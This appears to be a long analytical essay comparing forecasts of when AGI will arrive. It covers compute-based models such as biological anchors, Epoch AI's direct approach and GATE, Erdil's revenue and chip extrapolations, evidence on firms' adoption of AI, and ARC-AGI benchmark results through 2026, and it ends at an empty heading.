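In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared both models with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

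A simple calculation shows how much depends on the growth rate. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's range is around 3 × 10^34, which is 300 billion times as much. At 3.6-fold growth a year, effective compute would cover that distance in 21 years, by 2041. At 10.7-fold growth it would take 11 years and get there by 2031. (Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because her growth rates fall over time.)

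The choice of anchor affects the forecast date less than the wide range of anchors suggests. The highest anchor is 10 trillion times the lowest, but effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would cover that range in about 13 years. According to the retrospective, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's date.

Some critics had anticipated the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two guesses. He mostly blamed the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the algorithm forecast almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges. Eliezer Yudkowsky,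 who has long warned about the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors altogether. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first.

The essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the report while agreeing with most of the criticism of it. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force approach, so the year it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when AGI will arrive. On this reading, the report gave little reason to expect AGI around 2050 rather than earlier. The limit applies only if brute force would eventually work, which many people who forecast late dates doubt.

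Crox's date of 2030 has the same weakness. His growth rates are measured, but the amount of computation that AGI needs is still a guess based on brains and worms. If the requirement were 10^37, the long-horizon figure, the simple calculation above would give 2034 even at the faster rate.

### The direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computation AGI would require without relying on comparisons to the brain. Their "direct approach" uses scaling laws, which describe how text prediction improves as models get larger. As a model's predictions approach the best possible ones, its writing becomes harder to distinguish from a person's. They asked how much computation a model would need before an expert could no longer reliably tell its scientific papers from real ones. They reasoned that such a model could do much of the work of scientists.

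The answer depends on how much text the judge reads and how easily people are fooled. For the length of text, Epoch AI used a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A typical paper has about 5,600. From a poll of its own staff, Epoch AI estimated that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect one, a figure it calls perhaps the most subjective in the model. The result is an upper limit, since someone may find a way to produce good scientific reasoning that takes less computing power than imitation. Epoch AI therefore lowered it, in effect turning an estimate of 10^32 FLOP into 10^30.

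The current version of the model gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. An early version in 2023 had a median of 2036, and a later one had 2033. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its assumptions about growth in investment and in the efficiency of algorithms. Changes to such assumptions can move the median by seven years within a few months.

Epoch AI warns that the model's output does not represent the overall opinion of the people who built it, and Besiroglu has said that his colleagues tend to expect slower progress than the model predicts. The step from imitating papers to doing science is also doubtful, because an AI model could learn to write convincing descriptions of experiments without being able to plan them or notice when one has gone wrong.

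### Adding an economy

Cotra and the direct approach assume that investment follows a trend until it reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy that Erdil began, instead calculates how much investment would pay off. In the model, money buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the world's tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

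The gains come late because tasks depend on one another. A company whose software writes itself still has to wait for its lawyers. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a single number describes how strongly the unautomated tasks hold back the rest, and its default value is −0.65. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on a share *s* of all tasks while human workers stay in their old jobs. The economy's total labour then grows by a factor of

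(1 − *s*)^(−1/0.65).

If AI automates a third of all tasks, this factor is only 1.9. At 90% it is about 35, and at 99% about 1,200. The increase is larger if workers move to the tasks that AI can't do, but most of it still comes when nearly all tasks are automated. Investors who waited for the gains before buying chips would therefore add computing power slowly.

By default, the GATE model assumes that a single planner foresees the payoff from AI and immediately invests 20% of world output in it, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Even with more cautious assumptions about research, effective compute in the model consistently reaches the level needed to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045.

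Epoch AI's GATE model assumes that AI can do any task once there is enough computation, and that AI can replace manual workers without robots. Epoch AI says that the model's results are not its forecasts and depend on the assumptions a user chooses. The results show that the world could probably afford the computation by 2045 if computation is all that AGI requires.

### The cost of running AGI

Erdil based an April 2025 forecast on the computation needed to run AI rather than train it, because replacing every remote worker would require running an enormous number of copies. Erdil expected AI at first to need at least as much computation as the people it replaced.

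Erdil's main reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often harder for machines than what people find difficult. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make brains good at seeing and moving, but almost none to make them good at arithmetic. So computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation. At research tasks that require searching and reading many web pages, Erdil put the advantage at less than tenfold. He expected it to shrink further as AI took on the remaining tasks, because brains do those efficiently.

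Erdil assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the world's eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24. On current trends in chip prices, a dollar would buy 3 × 10^20 FLOP in twenty years. If the world then spent $10 trillion a year on computing, it would get 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year, or about 10^26 per second, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. Erdil took that as a natural point to expect AI's work to overtake human work in economic importance.

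At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second. All human brains together could perform 2,000 times as many. Nvidia sells most AI chips but not all, so the true gap was somewhat smaller. When chips catch up depends on how fast their number and speed grow. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, and the total computing power of all AI chips may have grown at a similar rate.

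| Yearly growth in total chip performance | Year it matches all human brains | Year it matches remote workers' brains during working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2031 | 2028 |
| 2.5-fold | 2033 | 2029 |
| 2-fold | 2035 | 2030 |
| 1.5-fold | 2043 | 2034 |
| 1.3-fold | 2053 | 2040 |

At the 2.5-fold annual rate, chips match the combined computing power of all human brains in 2033. For that to happen in the 2040s, growth would have to average between about 36% and 66% a year from 2025 onwards. Erdil's count gives a date in the 2040s only because he expects investment to slow sharply. If the stock of chips grew steadily from its 2024 level to his figure of 10^26 in 2045, it would pass the total for all brains in about 2040. The last five years are a margin in case AI uses computation less efficiently than people do.

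The last column of the table corrects a more basic problem. Erdil's argument is about remote workers, but he counts every brain in the world, including those of farmers, children and people asleep. Suppose a quarter of the world's 3.6 billion workers have remote jobs and work 40 hours a week. Their brains at work perform about 2 × 10^23 operations per second, only about 54 times what Nvidia's chips could do at the end of 2024. On this count, even 50% annual growth gives a date in the early 2030s.

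The figure for a single brain is also very uncertain, and estimates range from 10^12 to more than 10^18 operations per second. An error of a factor of 100 would move the date by five years at 2.5-fold annual growth, and by eleven years at 1.5-fold annual growth.

Another objection is that AI workers could be more productive than the average person. One training run can produce millions of copies of a very good worker, and companies would use scarce chips to replace their most productive employees first. Erdil accepted that this should matter in the long run but saw no sign of it in 2025. An H100, then Nvidia's standard chip for AI, performs about 10^15 operations per second, close to his estimate for the human brain. The AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 or equivalent, roughly world output per person, and that figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared.

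It may not have grown much since then either. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year. If the number of chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s by then, so the two companies' revenue was about $6,000 a year per H100 equivalent. Including other companies' revenue would raise the figure, but probably not tenfold. Revenue is a poor measure of ability, though, because competition can keep prices low however much work a chip does.

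### What happens when growth slows

Data centres cannot keep doubling in size for long. Epoch AI found that the cost and power consumption of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that continues, the largest one in 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts. Five more doublings would bring it to 288 gigawatts in 2035, more than half of average US electricity use. By 2040 it would need over twice the electricity that the world now generates.

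In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI examined possible bottlenecks in computing, power and data and found that developers could probably overcome each of them until 2030. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in computing power will start slowing around 2029.

Money may run short before electricity does. Companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach Erdil's figure of $10 trillion, about 9% of current world output, in 2031. Spending would need to grow by only about 25% a year to reach that figure in 2045.

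The coming slowdown in the growth of computing power gives forecasters a reason to put some probability on AGI soon and spread much of the rest over later decades. While computing power grows several-fold a year, developers quickly try scales that nobody has tried before, and any of them might be enough for AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived when the growth slows, developers will try far fewer new scales each year, so the chance of success in any one year will be smaller. AI Futures Project includes this slowdown in its forecasts, in which computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years.

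In 2022, Cotra revised her forecast to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. If it had not arrived by 2036, its chance of arriving would average about 6% a year until 2040, then fall to about 2% a year. She explained that the chance would fall because developers could not keep increasing their spending so quickly if it did not lead to transformative AI.

Under these conditions, a small change in a forecaster's probabilities can move the median by years. Suppose growth slows in 2032 and the chance of AGI is 2% a year from then on. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance before the slowdown has a median of about 2041. At 35% the median is 2045, and at 45% it is about 2037. Two people who disagree by ten percentage points about the next six years can therefore have medians eight years apart, even if they agree about the years after 2032. Toby Ord's median of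 2038 falls in the period when small changes of opinion have such large effects. So do both of Erdil's medians, which were about 2045 in April 2025 and 2040 by November 2026.

People who expect AGI soon reply that algorithms will keep improving after the construction boom ends. The figures seem to support them. If spending stopped growing, the same money would still buy about 27.5% more computing power each year, the rate that *GATE* uses. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 3.8-fold a year, slightly more than Cotra and Davidson expected when they assumed that spending would keep rising.

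But algorithms can't improve forever either. GATE assumes by default that they can become at most 10,000 times more efficient than in 2025, a limit they would reach in about eight years if their efficiency tripled each year. Its plausible range for this limit runs from 50 times to 100 million times, so improvements could run out in four years or last for seventeen. By contrast, the present type of chip would take more than forty years to reach the physical limit that GATE assumes, at the current rate of improvement.

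Erdil also doubts that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more chips. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and most of the important ideas seem to work only in very large models. If so, much of the apparently separate progress in algorithms results from growth in computing power and would slow with it. Erdil has worked on several attempts to measure this progress and thinks researchers understand it poorly. The threefold figure comes from years in which computing power was growing 3.6-fold a year, so it doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve without that growth.

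## Extrapolations from revenue and adoption

Erdil thinks AI revenue is a better guide to AI's useful ability than benchmark scores, and he relied heavily on revenue for his forecast of about 2045. People who expect AGI within a few years often point out how far AI has come since 2020 and how little seems to be left. He replies that they are extending a trend without specifying it. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do all of an accountant's job. The share of US output that goes to workers would be a more direct measure, but extending that trend gives a date a century or more away.

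Customers pay for AI that they expect to be useful, so revenue has some connection to real work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Erdil prefers Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to AI developers, large technology companies and other buyers.

### Erdil's threshold and three curves

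To forecast a date from revenue, Erdil estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work. US workers receive about 60% of GDP, and 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US accounts for roughly a quarter of world output, which implies a worldwide figure of about $30 trillion. Most countries have a smaller share of such jobs, so he lowered this to $20 trillion.

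Nvidia was a long way from that. In the quarter to October 2024 it earned $35.1 billion, according to the accounts that Nvidia (2025) published a year later. That is $140 billion a year, and it would have to double a little more than seven times to reach $20 trillion. In April 2025 Erdil compared three ways this could happen:

- If revenue kept growing exponentially, it would get there in seven to eight years.
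- If it grew in a straight line, it would take centuries. Since early 2023 Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace the remaining distance would take about 250 years.
- If the growth rate fell by about 30% each time revenue doubled, the date would lie somewhere in between. (In straight-line growth, the rate falls by half with each doubling.)

He thought the third curve was the most plausible. The straight line seemed far too pessimistic to him, but it was a sign that growth was already slowing, and very fast growth usually slows as revenue rises. He said the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not his conclusion that full automation is probably decades away.

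His example of a sudden slowdown is the internet industry. Internet companies worldwide earned less than $1 billion in 1990 and $800 billion in 2000, so their revenue doubled about every year. Growth then slowed roughly tenfold. Internet companies now earn less than $10 trillion a year, which is at most two more doublings after inflation.

Taken literally, the comparison would put AGI well past the 2040s. If AI revenue reached $800 billion and then doubled about every twelve years, it would take more than half a century to reach $20 trillion. Erdil expects faster growth because AI can do work, which internet companies mostly couldn't. Once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output can pay for more chips and research, which speeds growth up again. He doubts that AI research alone could start this loop earlier.

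### The same sum with newer accounts

Nvidia's growth has sped up since Erdil wrote. Its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Growth in the same quarter of 2025 was 62%. Revenue has also risen faster than the straight line Erdil drew. Nvidia now adds almost $60 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, about three times as much as when he drew it.

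From $463 billion a year, revenue has to double 5.4 more times to reach $20 trillion. At the present pace, each doubling takes just under a year. Under Erdil's rule, each takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before, so the next five take 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.1 years, and the last 0.4 of a doubling takes another 2.5. The total is about 14 years, or 16 if the growth rate falls smoothly instead of dropping once per doubling.

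The table gives the year in which revenue reaches $20 trillion. The dates are simple arithmetic from Nvidia's accounts, not Erdil's forecasts.

| | Starting from October 2025 | Starting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over the previous year | 62% | 103% |
| Doublings left | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Growth does not slow | 2035 | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | 2056–2062 | 2040–2043 |
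| Revenue rises by the same amount each year | About 2250 | About 2110 |

The newer accounts give a date in the early 2040s, a few years before the median of about 2045 that Erdil gave in April 2025. But with the previous year's accounts, the same rule gave a date sixteen to nineteen years later. Another year of unusually fast or slow growth could again move the date by a decade, so the method is little help in choosing between 2035 and 2045.

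The threshold matters just as much, because under Erdil's rule the last doublings take the longest. Employers would be unlikely to spend their entire wage bill on chips. Some of the money would go to AI companies and power stations, and competition might push the price of AI's work far below the wages it replaced. If AI could do all remote work by the time Nvidia earned $5 trillion a year, the date would move to 2032 or 2033, even with the slowdown. But wages will rise while revenue catches up. If the $20 trillion grows by 2% a year, the later date in the range moves from 2043 to 2047.

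### Sales of chips and sales of AI

Nvidia's customers buy chips for work they expect to have later, so its revenue partly reflects their optimism. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips also take time to install after delivery. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with much of the spending extending through 2045. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If developers like Anthropic have ordered too much, Nvidia's revenue could fall sharply without AI becoming less capable.

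There is also an error in the other direction, because some of the biggest buyers are switching to chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Sales of AI itself should be closer to what Erdil wants to measure. Anthropic's figures are the more reliable because it has filed accounts to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz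 (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to stronger models from competitors and thinks growth is probably picking up again.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, and reports of its revenue conflict. On 29 September 2026 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said in an interview that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Her figure fits better with The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which also relies on an unnamed source. A company that earned $10 billion in a quarter while growing by nearly half would end the quarter earning at a rate of about $49 billion a year.

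That rate hadn't risen by the end of November, according to unnamed sources cited by Hindustan Times. They mainly blame the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Customers may have gone to a competitor, so two flat months at one company don't mean that demand for AI has stalled.

Earlier in 2026, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year after it caught up with OpenAI, which had been growing three- to fourfold. In the third quarter, both companies grew by a little under 50%. Their combined revenue was $27 billion, and if it kept growing at that pace, it would be 4.7 times as large after a year. That is slower than at the start of 2026, when Todd measured an annualised rate of eightfold, but as fast as in 2025, when Erdil made his forecast.

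The combined revenue would have to double 7.5 times to reach $20 trillion a year. Without any slowdown that would happen in early 2030. If growth slows by Erdil's rule, it would happen between 2041 and 2043, almost the same dates as from Nvidia's accounts. The agreement is partly luck, because the developers' faster growth happens to make up for their lower revenue. (OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently, so adding them together is only a rough guide.)

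### Why growth might slow, and why it might not

Most people would expect growth to slow once AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes this expectation: the easy technical gains run out, products mature, and most of the likely customers have already signed up. Revenue might then double each year instead of tripling, and annual growth might later fall to 50% and eventually to 20–30%.

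Chips could impose a more definite limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world had more than 15 million. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore grow faster than chip production by renting a larger share of those chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that they may hold much of the world's computing power within a few years. After that, they could add computing power only about as fast as the world produces chips, and companies already invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI.

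World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026. If the developers' capacity eventually grows no faster than that, their revenue can keep growing 4.7-fold a year only if they earn more from each chip. In 2025 Erdil saw no sign of revenue per chip rising, and he thought it might fall by 2030 from his estimate of about $10,000 a year per H100.

Better data on chips now allow a check of the figure for individual companies, which is more informative than dividing two companies' revenue by every chip in the world. Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in December 2025. Its accounts imply revenue of about $2 billion that quarter, or nearly $7,000 a year per chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and its revenue that autumn comes to roughly $8,000 a year per chip. Both counts include chips used for research and training as well as those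 serving customers. Erdil's figure was still about right, if slightly high.

OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026. If its stock of chips grows three- or fourfold during the year, $50 billion of annualised revenue would be $7,000 to $10,000 per chip, which would still fit Erdil's pattern.

Anthropic's revenue has probably grown faster than its supply of chips. Its quarterly revenue grew more than eightfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. To keep revenue per chip constant, it would have needed the equivalent of about 10 million H100s by September, more than all five leading developers had used nine months before. It is unlikely to have had that many, since it has had to buy expensive short-term computing to keep up with demand. If its number of chips tripled instead, each earned about $19,000 a year. This is the best evidence in the accounts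 against Erdil's forecast of a slowdown, though it comes from one company over nine months.

Chip rental prices are another indicator. Todd says they normally fall by about 30% a year as newer chips replace older ones, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months. Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, explains why better AI could push them much higher. If an H100 could run a software engineer as good as a human one, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about fifteen times the market price. Ten million extra engineers might lower the value of each, though Patel isn't sure they would. A chip shortage alone can also raise prices for a while. Still, a rise lasting several years would be hard to reconcile with Erdil's view that revenue per chip will stay flat until AI has automated much of the economy.

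### Adoption by ordinary firms

Revenue can also lag behind ability, because firms take time to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, bases its account of AI on this delay. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and getting firms and professions to adopt them. Each step has its own speed, and adoption is slowest where mistakes can hurt people. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if laboratories keep making rapid progress.

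AI adoption in the US looks roughly as forecasters who expect AGI in the 2040s would predict. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). If the share kept rising at that pace, every firm would be using AI around 2039. But this measure counts a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI.

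Spending by the heaviest users has grown much faster. By September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, compared with about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express. They include over half of the Fortune 500. At companies of that size, however, one senior employee costs more than $100,000. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue.

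Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, but their output hasn't risen in proportion. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. One explanation is that producing software also includes deciding what to build and checking that it works. If coding had taken about 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would raise releases by 30%. The lack of a matching rise in downloads also suggests that people may not want much more software than they already have.

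Low adoption is good evidence about when AI will affect the economy, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can build AGI soon, because it could have two causes. Firms may be slow to use abilities that AI already has, or they may have tried AI and found that it can't do enough of the job. In the second case, AGI may be far off. The programming study fits the second explanation somewhat better, since programmers were quick to use AI and the rest of their work still slowed them down. But the study measured the effect of tools that help people write code, and a system that could also plan and check the work would remove much of that obstacle.

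People who expect AGI soon also argue that firms could adopt it without the decades of reorganisation that electric motors required. It could join a firm like a new remote employee, with an email account and a list of duties. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is fair for medicine, law and other fields where somebody has to be responsible for mistakes, but less convincing for an online business that can start out with AI workers.

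Erdil's revenue curves give a date for AGI only if customers buy AI about as soon as it can do the work. If adoption takes another ten years, revenue that reaches $20 trillion between 2040 and 2043 would mean that the necessary AI arrived in the early 2030s.

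## Whether present methods lack something essential

Firms may be slow to replace people with AI because AI can't yet do enough of the job. Several well-known researchers expect this shortfall to last until someone invents a new method, however many chips the industry buys. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

These researchers disagree about what is missing. Some say it is learning on the job, and others say it is a grasp of the physical world or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Such a gap supports a date in the 2040s only if present methods can't close it and methods that can will take a long time to find. Several of the researchers predicted what AI would fail at, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

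### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argued in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that the lack of continual learning limits the usefulness of language models more than any lack of intelligence. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each have one lesson and leave written notes for the next, so that none of them learns to play.

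Developers have good reasons not to keep adjusting a model's numbers while customers use it. Training on a new task changes numbers that older abilities depend on, so the model gets worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A company would also need a separate version of the model for each customer, or risk passing one customer's secrets to another.

Patel gave an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any desk job as easily as a person does. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning during 2026, but that matching people might take another five to ten years, which also points to the early or middle 2030s. He expects very fast progress after that, because copies of one model could each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned.

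Andrej Karpathy described the same gap in his October 2025 interview with Patel. He said that AI agents could not remember what people told them, were poor at using computers, and were not intelligent enough. He thought researchers could solve these problems, but his fifteen years or so in the field led him to expect that it would take about a decade.

Researchers have made some progress on forgetting since then. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model an example of a new skill and let it write its own answers. They then trained the model to answer the same way without the example. This harmed its older abilities less than ordinary training on human examples did, and a single model learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. Learning a few skills this way is much less than learning from a year in a job, but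 the result suggests that forgetting can be overcome.

Developers have also tried to make up for the missing memory with better notes. GPT-6 Astra has an experimental feature that lets it keep notes and search earlier parts of a long task, according to Latent Space. This might be enough for many jobs. An office worker who reads and writes 50,000 words a day would go through about 17 million tokens in a year, while leading models can typically take in about a million at once. A seventeenfold gap is not huge in computing, and a model that can search its notes doesn't have to reread all of them.

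Much of what people learn at work, such as which customer complaints are serious, is hard to write down. Models also use long texts less well than short ones. Astra lost ground on tests of reasoning over long texts, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

Hassabis, with his much earlier date, agrees with Karpathy that continual learning is unsolved but not about how long it will take to solve.

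Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed within months. In October 2025 he said they had been little help with nanochat, a small program he wrote for training a chatbot from scratch, because it was too unlike the code they were trained on. In January 2026 he wrote that agents now did about 80% of his coding, up from about 20% in November. In March he left an agent to improve nanochat's training by itself for about two days, and it found roughly 20 changes that together made training about 11% faster. He was writing about programming and did not withdraw his date for AGI, but one of the weaknesses behind that date had mostly disappeared in half a year, even though no one had solved continual learning.

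### Learning from few examples

People also need much less practice than AI. Teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo's system did, according to the subtitle of Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. If a teenager needs 50 hours behind the wheel, Waymo's system would have needed 500,000 hours, or 57 years of nonstop driving. The gap is even wider for language. Children encounter fewer than about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

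If AI systems need many examples to learn a task, that would delay AGI, because many kinds of work leave few examples. Developers can find billions of lines of ordinary code but hardly any detailed records of how someone rescued a failing factory.

Comparing how quickly a sixteen-year-old and an AI learn a new skill is somewhat unfair to the AI. The sixteen-year-old has spent sixteen years learning to see and move, with a brain that evolution had already shaped. A trained language model also has a head start, and it can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. A fairer test is how quickly a trained model learns something unlike its training material.

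### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure intelligence, which he defines as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. By this definition, a program that plays excellent chess after millions of practice games is skilled but not very intelligent.

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, each left grid might contain several shapes, and each right grid only the largest one, coloured red. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond basics such as counting and recognising objects. Most people find many of them easy.

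Every ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles helps little. Chollet therefore expected the benchmark to resist scaling. He argued that the belief in scaling had led people to confuse memorised skill with general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He wanted systems that solve each new problem by combining reusable pieces, and that add the new pieces they discover to a library.

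The scores supported Chollet for five years. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, got about 5% in 2024. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models were drawing money away from other ideas. (TechRadar republished the remark as a quote of the day in October 2026, but it is not a good guide to what he thinks now.) About six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

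Both sides could claim this as a victory. Chollet had said that larger models of the same kind would fail, and o3 was one of the new reasoning models. Optimists could reply that o3 was still a language model, and that the missing method had taken months rather than a decade to arrive.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, came out in March 2025, and the best score that May was about 3%. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited GPT models' nearly flat scores on this test as part of its argument against rapid progress. Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% by the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's own September figures put GPT-6 Astra at 95%.

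Practice accounts for some of that rise. Chollet wrote in February 2026 that the big companies had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2. A score shows less ability to cope with novelty when it comes after practice on thousands of similar puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3

For the next version, ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, replaced the grid puzzles with small computer games that have no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan a series of moves. The test also counts actions, so a program that wins after trying everything scores lower than one that quickly understands the game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, and people can solve all of the games.

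When the games came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. Chollet said then that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The scores below all come from the foundation's Standard harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves.

| Model | Date | Score | Source |
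|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Pixel Magazine |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a much higher score, 99.9%, and says that the model "saturates" the test. The foundation confirmed that score, but on the Provider Adapter harness rather than the Standard one. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports exaggerated the improvement by comparing Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

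The higher score is still informative. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning hardly gives it an unfair advantage, since people who play a game also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI had already reported that these two settings tripled Sol's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). According to a comment by intenex on the forum Hacker News, the scorecard for Astra gives an estimate of around 30% for Sol with them. Astra is therefore far better than Sol on either harness.

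The Standard score seems to depend a good deal on how well a model keeps notes. Astra got 17.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which is odd if the test measures only reasoning. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Chollet's foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people do, even in games it could win. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. In these games at least, Astra learned from less experience than people needed, which was the ability sceptics had most reason to think AI lacked.

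### How Chollet and Marcus responded

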